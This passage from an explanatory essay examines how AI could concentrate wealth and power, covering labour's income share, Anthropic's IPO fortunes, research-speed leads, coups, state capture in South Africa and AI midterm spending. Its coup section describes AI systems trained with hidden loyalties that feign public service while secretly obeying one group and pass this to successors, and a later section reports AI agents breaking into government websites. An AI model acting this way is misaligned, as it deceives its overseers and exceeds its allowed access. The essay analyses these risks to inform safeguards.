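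Albrecht also disputes the remedy. Trammell and Patel call a steep, worldwide tax on capital essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht argues that if savers insist on a fixed return after tax, they will fund fewer machines until the return before tax rises enough to offset the tax. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall.

In the example, suppose savers need a 15 per cent return after tax and the government takes a quarter of what capital earns. Capital must then earn 20 per cent before tax, which moves the economy from the second row of the table to the third. Wages drop from 2.6 times their starting level to 1.5 times. Even if the government gave all the revenue to workers, their income would be only about twice the starting wage. An agreement between all countries would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but it wouldn't make them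 build more capital.

This result applies to the long run. When a tax begins, the machines already exist, so their owners bear most of the cost. The result also depends on savers stopping investment when their return falls below a fixed level, but some very rich people may keep investing because they have little else to do with the money. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, but they are describing a stage when wages are a tiny part of income. Albrecht is mostly concerned with the decades before that, when most people would still live on their wages, so they could both be right.

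### Work that people want from people

Some goods lose their value to buyers if a machine makes them. Robots could not replace the performers in a concert by human musicians, for example, even if they played just as well. If people kept wanting such goods, labour might keep a large share of income at any level of automation.

Trammell examined this possibility three months later in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), published by a research organisation of that name. He starts with the best case for labour, a consumer whose satisfaction is

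u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1, so this consumer cares much more about machine-made goods. But the consumer gradually has enough of them. If L stays at 1, human work takes 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. Once people have a warehouse full of everything else, they would rather have a concert ticket than another warehouse.

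Trammell thinks this probably won't happen, partly because natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented products would be scarce as well as human work. People and governments also buy things such as weapons, lawyers and advertising to beat each other, and may never feel they have enough. Mining already makes up 1.2 per cent of the US economy, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 per cent.

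Many passengers prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and would still prefer it if the driver worked for free. Enjoying human work also takes time. As machine-made entertainment improves, spending an evening at a human performance means giving up something better, so even a free ticket might not be worth taking.

The Forethought essay gives most weight to the invention of new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually own enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly all their money on songs. That didn't happen because inventors kept producing things that no number of horses could replace. Coca-Cola's original drink made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up under a fifth today, although many people still prefer it.

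The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer Americans spend a larger part of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to make. This should have raised labour's share of income as the country got richer, but that share fell because companies kept finding new uses for capital.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from chess. Computers have beaten the best humans for decades, yet people still pay more in total to watch humans play. Trammell grants that sport and some other performances may keep their appeal. Demand for human workers is harder to predict in jobs such as nursing and teaching, which employ far more people than entertainment. Patients and pupils have so far had little choice but to rely on humans, so nobody can tell how much they would pay for a human once a machine was equally good.

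Even a high labour share might not help most workers. A few famous performers could earn nearly all labour income. If a small group owned the capital, everyone else would work largely for that group and depend on its tastes.

### Has labour's share already fallen?

American employees received 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in wages and benefits in the third quarter of 2026. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share is below half. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) also attributes the figure to the Commerce Department.

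The 50.4 per cent of gross domestic income that did not go to employees includes profits, but also taxes on production, the earnings of the self-employed, rents and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. That replacement cost grows when companies fill data centres with chips that are soon obsolete, so employees' share of gross income can fall without anybody else getting richer.

Corporate profits have nonetheless grown quickly. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that they rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third.

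A separate official measure of labour's share covers businesses outside farming and counts part of self-employed income as pay for labour. It was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The two percentages measure different things, so the three-point difference between them doesn't show a further drop between the quarters.

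Workers' share of US income began falling decades before ChatGPT, so the decline is hard to blame on AI. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that the business measure fell from 66.2 per cent in late 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026, and was between 54 and 57 per cent in most years since 2010. The Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), while Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) dates it to the 1980s. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay also mostly came before the AI boom.

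But the share has now dropped below its range of the past fifteen years, and AI could be contributing in two ways. Companies may be using it to replace workers, or the building boom may be raising the profits of chipmakers and their suppliers without replacing anybody. The second effect would fade when the building slowed. National totals can't separate the two, but comparing similar companies or occupations that adopted AI at different times would give better evidence.

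### The owners of Anthropic

Share ownership shows more directly who has gained from AI so far. On Anthropic's first day of trading, the investor Steven Rattner compared the stakes of its founders and employees with the wealth of poorer Americans (Herbst gives the figures).

| | People | Combined wealth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders and employees (their stakes only) | About 5,300 | $433 billion | $82 million each |
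| Poorest third of US households | About 45 million households | $432 billion | $9,600 per household |

Common Dreams' *Anthropic Team Now Worth More Than Bottom Third of All US Households* (2026) reports the same comparison, and *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.* (Fore, 2026) gives a similar figure of $430 billion for the staff's holdings. The next day the shares fell by 8.5 per cent, which reduced the holdings to about $396 billion, less than the wealth of the bottom third of households.

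The founders' share was $163 billion. How much employees held depended heavily on when they joined. *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (Smith, 2026) quotes an estimate that, if the whole company were worth $2 trillion, people hired by the end of 2024 would average more than $100 million each and those hired in 2026 would have $10 million to $20 million. The real sums were smaller because the company was worth about a fifth less than $2 trillion after listing.

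These fortunes fit Trammell and Patel's point about private companies, since most of the growth came before the public could buy shares. An outsider who bought at the opening price of $111.50 had lost about 20 per cent by the following evening. But many of the winners were employees who received shares for their work, not heirs or large investors. The case therefore also shows wealth moving to new people, which Trammell and Patel expect to stop under full automation.

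Founders and staff own only about a quarter of Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, lists Amazon and Google among the other large winners. Both are public companies, so pension savers receive part of those gains. But the richest 1 per cent of households own more than half of all public shares, so most of the gains still go to people already rich.

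The comparison with the poorest third partly reflects how little those households own after subtracting their debts. Elon Musk became a trillionaire when SpaceX went public in June, so he alone already had more than twice their combined wealth. The comparison also doesn't show that Anthropic took anything from them. A share price reflects expected profits, and Anthropic's value of about $1.5 trillion is roughly 200 times its latest quarter's adjusted operating profit, annualized. Investors are betting that this wealth will last, but much of it could disappear if competition keeps margins as thin as Goldstein and Salib expect.

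Owners may also give some of their wealth away. Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. How far this would spread the wealth depends on how fast the recipients spend it. American foundations generally have to spend only 5 per cent of their assets a year, so a foundation that earned 6 per cent could meet the rule and still grow.

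## Can a short lead become lasting power?

Fortunes usually take years to build, and other people can see them growing. A developer that used AI to do its research might gain an advantage much faster and in private. Today's leading developers are only months apart, so much depends on what a company or government could do with a few months' lead.

### When three months are worth thirty

Suppose two developers improve their systems at the same pace, and one is three months ahead, a gap many customers would hardly notice. On 1 January the leader's AI takes over its research, and progress becomes ten times as fast. The rival reaches the same point on 1 April. By then the leader is ahead by 30 months of ordinary progress, although its lead is still only three months by the calendar.

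*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example of what that much progress can mean. In early 2023 the best models did little better than guessing on difficult science questions, and about two years later the best models at the time beat PhD-level experts.

An "intelligence explosion" is a period in which AI does AI research and progress speeds up sharply as a result. Suppose a developer with a three-month lead starts doing research ten times faster on 1 January. By 1 April, its lead has grown to 30 months' worth of research at the old pace. If its rival's research also runs ten times faster from that date, the gap stays at 30 months' worth. It widens further only if the pace keeps rising.

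A growth function makes this exact. Let a developer's capability after t years be e^(t^n). If a follower starts d years later, the leader's capability divided by the follower's is

e^(t^n − (t−d)^n)

When n is 1, the ratio is e^d for every t. When n is 2, it is e^(2dt − d²), which grows with t. The table gives the ratio for a three-month lead, so d is 0.25.

| Growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 10 years |
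|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = ½ (slowing down) | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| n = 1 (steady) | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| n = 2 (speeding up) | 1.55 | 2.55 | 6.9 | 139 |

In every row, the follower reaches each level exactly three months after the leader. But when n is 2, the leader makes more and more progress in those three months.

A ratio of 139 doesn't make the leader 139 times as powerful. Suppose the ratio measures effective computing power, which counts better methods as extra chips. If performance rises with the 0.1 power of computing, as in the earlier example about fast followers, the leader's system would perform about 64 per cent better. Nobody knows how much better a system would have to perform to outwit a government.

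### How fast is research speeding up?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a three-month lead is equivalent to six months of progress at the earlier rate.

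Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI itself, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

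Doubling the rate of progress takes far more than twice the research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods. If each used to supply half, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that progress takes nine times the labour.

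Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times the labour, then raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. By Cotra's arithmetic, a tenfold increase in overall progress would need methods to improve 19 times as fast, which would take about 360 times the labour unless the company also had more computing power for experiments.

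Cotra doesn't find this reassuring, because better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

Computing power may explain more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR's figure suggests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers faster, a company has every reason to give them more chips for experiments. Counting this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In the model behind this figure, progress in methods is proportional to

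labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

so ten times the labour with the same chips gives only about 3.5 times the progress. If that is right, a leader can't turn a small lead into a huge one without a large supply of chips, which suppliers and governments could withhold. Tadepalli concludes that regulators should consider limiting the computing power companies use for research.

Progress is harder to accelerate outside AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in subjects such as mathematics and computer science, where reasoning and simulation can achieve a lot, and much less in drug development and particle physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. A leader might therefore have software years ahead of anyone else's while its new medicine was still in an ordinary trial. Weapons also require factories and testing. An advantage in political strategy and persuasion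 could come first because it requires neither.

### Governments that depend on one company

Cotra argued in June 2026 that a company with a big enough lead could overpower governments. The premise is that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use it to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and auditors may need it to spot new kinds of fraud. This defense works while several systems are about equally good. But if one pulled far ahead, it might be the only system able to detect or stop its own misuse.

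If the company sold that system, the police and the army would come to depend on it. Cotra worries that the company might have trained it to put the chief executive's orders above the normal chain of command. The government would then be like one staffed entirely by foreign double agents. Even without such training, the system would give the company leverage, because the government could not easily do without it. When the US defence department fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement within a day. By contrast, a department with only one possible supplier would have to give in or lose its defences.

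The company could instead keep its best system for itself. Cotra thinks it could then plausibly use a vast workforce of superhuman experts to quickly develop weapons that threatened the US military. This is less plausible than dependence, at least for the first few months, because the company would also have to manufacture the weapons, and people outside it would probably notice the factories.

### Replacing the people whom rulers need

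Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours survey, gives a broader reason why a small group with superhuman AI could become so powerful. Large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run its business. Leaders have to persuade these people that the work is acceptable, or at least worth doing for the money, but a group with enough capable AI would not have to persuade anyone.

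Hadshar describes three ways this could concentrate political power. The group might use AI to seize an existing institution, grow so rich that institutions no longer mattered, or distort what everyone else knew so that they could not recognise the danger or organise against it. Each makes the others easier. For example, a group that controlled a government could also control what people heard about it.

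*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the most abrupt of these possibilities. Even dictators today need soldiers, civil servants and a working population, which limits their power. The paper identifies three developments that could remove this limit.

One way a short lead could become lasting power is through a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader. If these systems replaced enough soldiers and officials, the leader would need few human supporters to take or keep power. Strikes would also put little pressure on the leader, because machines could do the strikers' work.

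AI systems could also be given hidden loyalties during training, so that they appear to serve the public or the law while secretly serving whoever instilled the loyalty. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk here, especially if AI has already replaced the employees who might have noticed. A system could then pass its loyalty on to the next generation of AI systems, which it helps to build.

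The last danger is that only a few senior people in a company or government might be able to use superhuman systems for strategy, persuasion, cyber operations or weapons research. They could gradually build up power while their institutions still looked normal from outside.

In all of these scenarios, the AI remains under human control. Even a system with a hidden loyalty, which disobeys its official operator, does exactly what somebody else wants. To reduce the risk, Davidson and colleagues recommend clear rules on legitimate use, audits for hidden loyalties, and government purchases from several independent suppliers.

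### A 23 per cent chance?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

Most of this risk involves a president, prime minister or dictator. The two routes that contribute the most are an autocratic state pulling ahead of democratic ones in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8 per cent. They are less likely mainly because the company would have to get past its own government, which could notice it becoming too powerful and would have the means to stop it.

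These probabilities all rest on gut estimates. To get them, nonplus combined estimates of whole outcomes with a simple model based on estimates of smaller steps, and gave wide ranges. Dividing a question into steps can reveal hidden assumptions, but it doesn't provide evidence about them.

Small changes in the guesses can also have large effects. If a hypothetical route has five steps, each with a 75 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole route has a 24 per cent chance. At 65 per cent per step, that falls to 12 per cent, and at 85 per cent it rises to 44 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether an unprecedented event has a 65 or an 85 per cent chance.

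Even experts' estimates can depend heavily on the wording of the question. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could automate all human *tasks* by 2047. The same survey's estimate for all human *occupations* was 2116.

*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, another online post, gives a more than 50 per cent chance that the world is heading by default for stable autocracy. This figure is very different from the earlier estimate, but the two do not directly conflict because stable autocracy is a broader outcome than rule by fewer than 25 people. The post's author expects parts of the argument to be wrong.

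Agreement among people who study this risk is weaker evidence than it might seem, because there are few of them and some of their work is linked to the same organisation. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen such people. Forethought produced the coup study and employs Hadshar, and the 23 per cent estimate appeared in its newsletter.

The figure is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it can't support precise comparisons. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that both of its starting assumptions held would put the overall probability at only about 12 per cent. The outcome is also more extreme than a successful coup, since a group that seized the US government would still face the rest of the world, which produces about three-quarters of global output. nonplus's ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because people can examine the claim behind it, that governments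 can stop companies but stopping a government is much harder.

### Rivals close behind

If several developers automated their research within weeks of each other, none would have long to exploit a new ability before the others had it too. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that an intelligence explosion might fizzle out and let slower developers catch up. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "not much" among the possible outcomes of somebody building artificial general intelligence. Bottlenecks might slow progress, competitors might soon catch up, and governments might cope. Rivals can also learn by imitating the leader's system, though much less easily if the leader keeps it in-house.

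But close competition can also create a monopoly by giving a government a reason to merge rival projects. In a hypothetical scenario by Hadshar, an American company called Apex AI automates its research in 2029, with competitors in the United States and China only months behind. Fearing that China will overtake the United States, the US government puts all American AI development under one secret council. Apex uses its early lead to win three of the nine seats and supply the council's AI advisers. By 2035, its executives are steering the council's decisions without having staged a coup.

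Competition also discourages developers from slowing down, because one that did so alone would lose its place to the next. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry in September to improve its models more slowly. At the time, METR was finding that his company's progress had doubled.

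A balance of power among rivals would not necessarily protect anyone else. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that automation shifts power even when no group has a decisive lead. If five governments had equally good systems, none could easily conquer the others, but each could stop depending on its own workers and soldiers.

### Would a government step in?

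American officials have several legal ways to restrain a developer, from export controls to a takeover authorised by Congress. But they would have to notice the danger and act before the company became too powerful or too useful to confront.

Speed is a serious problem because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, technology can accelerate without people or institutions doing so. They imagine the history of the past century running ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. The Supreme Court took eight weeks to rule on President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which was fast for a court. In that time, a company whose research ran at ten times the normal pace would make about a year and a half of ordinary progress. AI advisers could help officials decide more quickly,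 but elections and many legal procedures follow fixed timetables.

Governments may also choose not to act. Görgen reports that OpenAI's agents got into the websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026, and that the company confirmed this in late September. Within days, President Trump signed the agreement that lets AI companies police themselves. He still might not tolerate a company that openly challenged his authority, because a president has much stronger reasons to resist a rival for power than to punish a break-in. A company that wanted to dominate the government would do better to avoid looking like a rival, for instance by making itself indispensable.

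The state's power is no safeguard if the head of government is part of the plan. In the 2026 defence dispute, which Stead and Hobbs call a warning shot, Anthropic could refuse the department's demands and go to court. If a president and a company agreed from the start, the company would not refuse, and courts might not learn of the arrangement in time. Legislators, other companies and foreign governments might still object, but they would know less than the people they were trying to stop.

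### Would insiders go along?

Mature democracies almost never have coups, partly because a coup takes so many people. Political scientists model coups as coordination games, in which each officer wants to join only if enough others will. If a plot needs three people, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of going along, the chance that all of them do is 86 per cent. With 20 people it is 36 per cent, and with 200 it is far below one in a thousand. Real officers watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, but the number of people still matters a great deal.

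The LessWrong post applies this to democracies, which rely on a shared sense of who the legitimate ruler is, many officials who can each block a decision, and professional norms. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* argues that all these protections depend on a would-be ruler needing many people to cooperate. The long record of stable democracies is therefore weak evidence about a state whose army and civil service are mostly machines.

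Dictators have a similar problem with their own staff. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that capable subordinates are the most dangerous, since a general who wins wars is well placed to seize power. So dictators have usually preferred loyal but mediocre subordinates and put up with bad government. In a joint article, Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argue that AI could let dictators avoid this trade-off by monitoring officials more closely or replacing them.

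The "good luck" in Gunitsky's title suggests that this may be hard. China tried the first approach with Zero Trust, a system that cross-referenced government databases to find corrupt officials. By 2019 some local governments had switched it off, reportedly because officials resisted it. Replacing people would probably provoke more resistance than watching them, because generals have little reason to help install machines that would take their jobs. A leader would need the generals' cooperation until the machines were ready.

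Hidden loyalties also endanger the ruler. A dictator who bought an automated army would have to trust the company that trained it or employ engineers to check its loyalty. Those engineers would be in the same position as the general who wins wars. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) likewise argue that AI has inherent weaknesses and does not solve all of an autocrat's problems.

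Members of a small ruling group could also turn on each other. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* argues that even the prospect of so much influence encourages corruption and power struggles. AI company leaders have already fought each other in boardrooms and in court. But a struggle at the top would not necessarily return power to the public, because the winner could end up controlling the same obedient AI systems with fewer colleagues to restrain him.

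### Could people defend themselves with AI?

Ordinary people can use AI too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Steve Feldstein and others, describes how AI helps authoritarian leaders repress people faster and on a larger scale, but also helps activists organise and expose corruption. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) describes how citizens could use AI agents to compare a politician's claims with the evidence and with the politician's earlier statements. Most voters lack the time and expertise to do this by hand.

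A model several months behind the frontier should be good enough to read public records, because they don't get harder to read when the government buys a better system. It might be useless for detecting a hidden loyalty in a more advanced model, or for defending a network against attacks that only the newest system can devise. In August 2026, the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. If frontier research ran ten times faster, the same gap would contain 40 to 70 months of progress at the current pace.

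People would also need AI they could trust. In Hadshar's scenario, citizens ask their AI advisers about a merger that would give one company control of most American computing power for AI. The advisers, which are weaker versions of the merging companies' models, argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest. Downloadable models would offer some protection from this, since users can run and test them without the developer's permission.

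Exposing an abuse helps only if somebody can do something about it. Today a leaked document can bring down a minister because voters, colleagues or the police may act on it. If a ruler controlled an automated police force, an activist with an excellent AI could still find and publish such a document, but the ruler might have no reason to resign.

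## What do captured states and resource-rich states show?

No government has yet been able to do without human officials, soldiers and taxpayers all at once, but there are two partial precedents. In some countries, private firms have paid officials to shape the rules that govern them. In others, governments have drawn their revenue from oil or minerals and so depended less on their people's taxes. With a controlled AI, a developer might spend its profits on shaping the law, or a government might draw its revenue from AI and have less reason to look after everyone else.

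### Paying to write the rules

In *State Capture Matters* (2024), the economist Daniel Kaufmann recalls going to Kyiv soon after the Soviet collapse to open the World Bank's mission there. When he needed an office, a ministry official wanted him to promise tens of thousands of dollars to a private account in Vienna, and he walked out.

That official wanted a bribe for a service. Kaufmann and his colleagues Joel Hellman and Geraint Jones suspected that firms do more damage when they pay officials to shape the rules. They called this state capture and measured it in *Seize the state, seize the day* (2000).

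In the summer of 1999, interviewers questioned owners and senior managers in 22 formerly communist countries, usually at 125 to 150 firms per country but at 552 in Russia. They asked how much six practices had affected the firm's business: the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees, criminal verdicts and commercial judgments; the misuse of central bank funds; and illegal donations to political parties. A country's capture index is the share of firms reporting a significant effect, averaged over the six practices. It ranged from 6 per cent in Uzbekistan to 41 per cent in Azerbaijan, with Russia and Ukraine both at 32 per cent.

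A separate question identified the "captors", the roughly 9 per cent of firms in the sample that had themselves paid officials to influence laws or regulations. The table gives average real sales growth over the previous three years.

| | High-capture countries | Low-capture countries |
|---|---|---|
| Captors | 31.1% | 13.0% |
| Other firms | 8.3% | 20.9% |

Where capture was common, captors grew nearly four times as fast as other firms. The other firms grew much more slowly than their counterparts in low-capture countries. Hellman and Kaufmann report in *State Capture in Transition* that captors in high-capture countries were also more than five times as likely as other firms to say their property had become more secure. The captors were buying private protection from a state that did not protect businesses in general.

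The study's regression compares firms of similar size, origin and industry. By its estimates, a captor's sales growth differs from that of a similar firm by about

−23 + 120 × c

percentage points, where c is the country's capture index written as a fraction. In Hungary, where c was 0.07, capturing the state would have cost a firm about 15 points of growth. In Russia it would have added about 15. The break-even point is an index of 19 per cent, and no country scored between 16 and 21. The first number in the formula is only marginally significant, so the break-even point is rough. But the pattern suggests that capture feeds on itself, because buying laws pays best where other firms already do it.

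Officials might instead have been extorting money from the fastest-growing firms. To test this, Hellman and colleagues used a firm's age and how insecure its property had been to predict whether it would become a captor, and got almost the same estimates. This test is only partly convincing, because a firm's age can affect its growth in other ways.

The captors, which paid bribes to shape the rules, were mostly newer private firms with weak connections. The firms that could shape the rules without paying were older and often state-owned, and their sales grew by 32 per cent. Only 21 of the 343 firms in these two groups belonged to both. An AI developer whose systems ran a country's ministries would be more like the older, well-connected firms, and might never need to bribe anyone.

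The original definition of state capture, which requires illicit payments, is therefore too narrow for AI. Hellman and Kaufmann now include legal influence, such as lobbying and campaign finance, because those who have captured a state can also decide what is legal there. Kaufmann has since built an index for 172 countries using this broader definition. By this measure, capture seems to be a bigger problem in rich countries than their low rates of bribery imply. But the broader definition also makes capture harder to distinguish from successful lobbying.

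Capture was much rarer in countries with strong civil liberties, even among those that had reformed their economies at the same pace. Hellman and Kaufmann conclude that competition for political influence, as well as in the market, is one of the best defences against capture. Belarus and Uzbekistan also had low capture scores, but because their governments were so dominant that private firms had little chance to capture them. This did not make the people living there any freer.

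### South Africa under Jacob Zuma

Hellman and Kaufmann wrote *State Capture in Transition* as evidence for the Zondo Commission, a judicial inquiry in South Africa that heard more than 300 witnesses. They knew of no other country that had investigated its own capture so systematically.

The captors were the Guptas, three brothers from India with interests in computers, mining and the media. They employed President Zuma's son Duduzane. Mail & Guardian's *Zondo* (2022) reports the commission's finding that Zuma was central to the scheme during his presidency, from 2009 to February 2018. Zuma and the Guptas have denied wrongdoing.

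The scheme began with appointments at state-owned companies. Zuma's government put Brian Molefe in charge of Transnet, which runs the railways and ports, and later moved him to Eskom, the electricity company. Henk Bester, an engineering executive, testified that Salim Essa, a Gupta associate, had told him before the move that Molefe would run Eskom.

The next step was to make the companies overpay. The commission described how Transnet executives raised cost estimates, restricted contracts to bidders they preferred and then enlarged the contracts (Daily Maverick, 2022). The estimated cost of Transnet's biggest purchase, 1,064 locomotives, rose from 38.6 billion rand to 54.5 billion. Essa's company Tequesta received 2.8 billion rand. The commission also found reasonable grounds to suspect that Essa and Transnet's finance chief, Anoj Singh, had tried to make Bester's firm hire subcontractors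 they had chosen as a condition of getting a contract.

The commission's volume *The Capture of Eskom* covers the pressure on Eskom officials over coal contracts for the family's mines. The Mail & Guardian reports that Eskom also paid 1.6 billion rand, allegedly unlawfully, to the consultancy McKinsey and to Trillian, a firm linked to Essa. McKinsey later repaid its fees.

Some of the effort went into silencing opposition. State companies paid millions to a Gupta newspaper, and the London public-relations firm Bell Pottinger helped spread the story that Zuma's critics were agents of "white monopoly capital". The Economist's *The rot that spread* adds that, according to the commission, the state's spy agency helped the chair of South African Airways crush her enemies. She denied wrongdoing.

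The Treasury, which could refuse to fund bad deals, was harder to capture. Mcebisi Jonas, the deputy finance minister, testified that one of the Guptas had offered him 600 million rand in 2015 to become finance minister and cooperate. Jonas refused. That December Zuma dismissed the finance minister anyway and appointed a little-known member of parliament. The currency fell so sharply that Zuma replaced the new minister after four days.

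The commission traced 57 billion rand (roughly $3.8 billion) of state spending on tainted contracts. The Conversation's *State capture in South Africa* puts Transnet's part at 41 billion, or 72 per cent, and Bizcommunity puts Eskom's at 14.7 billion. The Guptas did not pocket all of this, because some of the contracts delivered real goods. But Raymond Zondo, the judge who led the inquiry, thought the total was probably only a small part of the true figure. It leaves out much of the wider damage. For example, *State Capture Central* (Nicolson, 2022) recounts how the board of the arms maker Denel destroyed the company to benefit the family.

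It took several institutions to stop the scheme. In 2016 the Public Protector, an independent watchdog, published an investigation and ordered a judicial inquiry. Zuma challenged the order in court and lost. The main banks closed the Guptas' accounts, and in 2017 journalists published a large cache of the family's leaked emails. That December the governing party chose Cyril Ramaphosa as its new leader over Zuma's preferred candidate by 179 votes out of about 4,700. If 90 delegates had switched sides, Ramaphosa would have lost and the scheme might have continued. Two months after the vote, the party forced Zuma out as president.

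The Guptas had a friend in office whose government's contracts made them rich, so they did not need a great fortune to begin with. The commercial route that begins with a profitable AI can therefore also run in reverse, with political access coming before wealth.

Jonas turned down a bribe and later testified about it. A procurement department run by obedient AI would have fewer people who could do either.

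According to The Conversation, the Guptas also failed because they harmed their hosts, which the most successful parasites never do. They took so much from companies that the companies began to collapse, and everybody could see it. An AI company that captured a government but kept the trains and electricity running would give voters much less reason to object.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The American AI industry has already tried openly to influence who writes its rules, mainly through super PACs. These campaign groups may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

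The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future started with around $100 million, including $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and large gifts from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook in place of state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says it also aims to punish lawmakers who push for state rules. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own gifts went to an associated non-profit on condition that it did not spend them on elections, but that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First.

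Their main battle was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who ran in a Democratic congressional primary. The two networks spent $21.3 million on that race, about two-fifths of all they spent on primaries. Public First, which supported Bores, spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future did against him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the industry mostly avoided close races. By Sledge's count, only 5 per cent of its direct spending had gone to contested general-election seats by late October. Its largest spending on a contested seat was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow,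 2026) also found that pro-AI groups struggled to turn spending into victories.

A group's win rate is a poor measure of its influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI groups modelled themselves. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in about 92 per cent of its races, but its candidate was already the favourite in most of them. It won all 74 of those races and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half its money went to losing candidates. Still, giving to a certain winner rewards loyalty. White argues that much of the group's power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of it, and that its defeats have weakened that fear.

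These results are encouraging, but they come from one election that the Democrats won by a wide margin, so many of the Republicans the industry supported might have lost anyway. The sums were also small for the industry. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone takes in $79 million in revenue in less than half a day. An industry a hundred times richer could spend far more, including where voters have no say. Weeks before the election, company leaders signed the White House commitment that leaves them to supervise themselves.

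The split between the networks probably mattered too. Hellman and Kaufmann would expect competition for influence to make capture harder, and here each side paid to expose the other. A single dominant developer would face no such opponent in its own industry.

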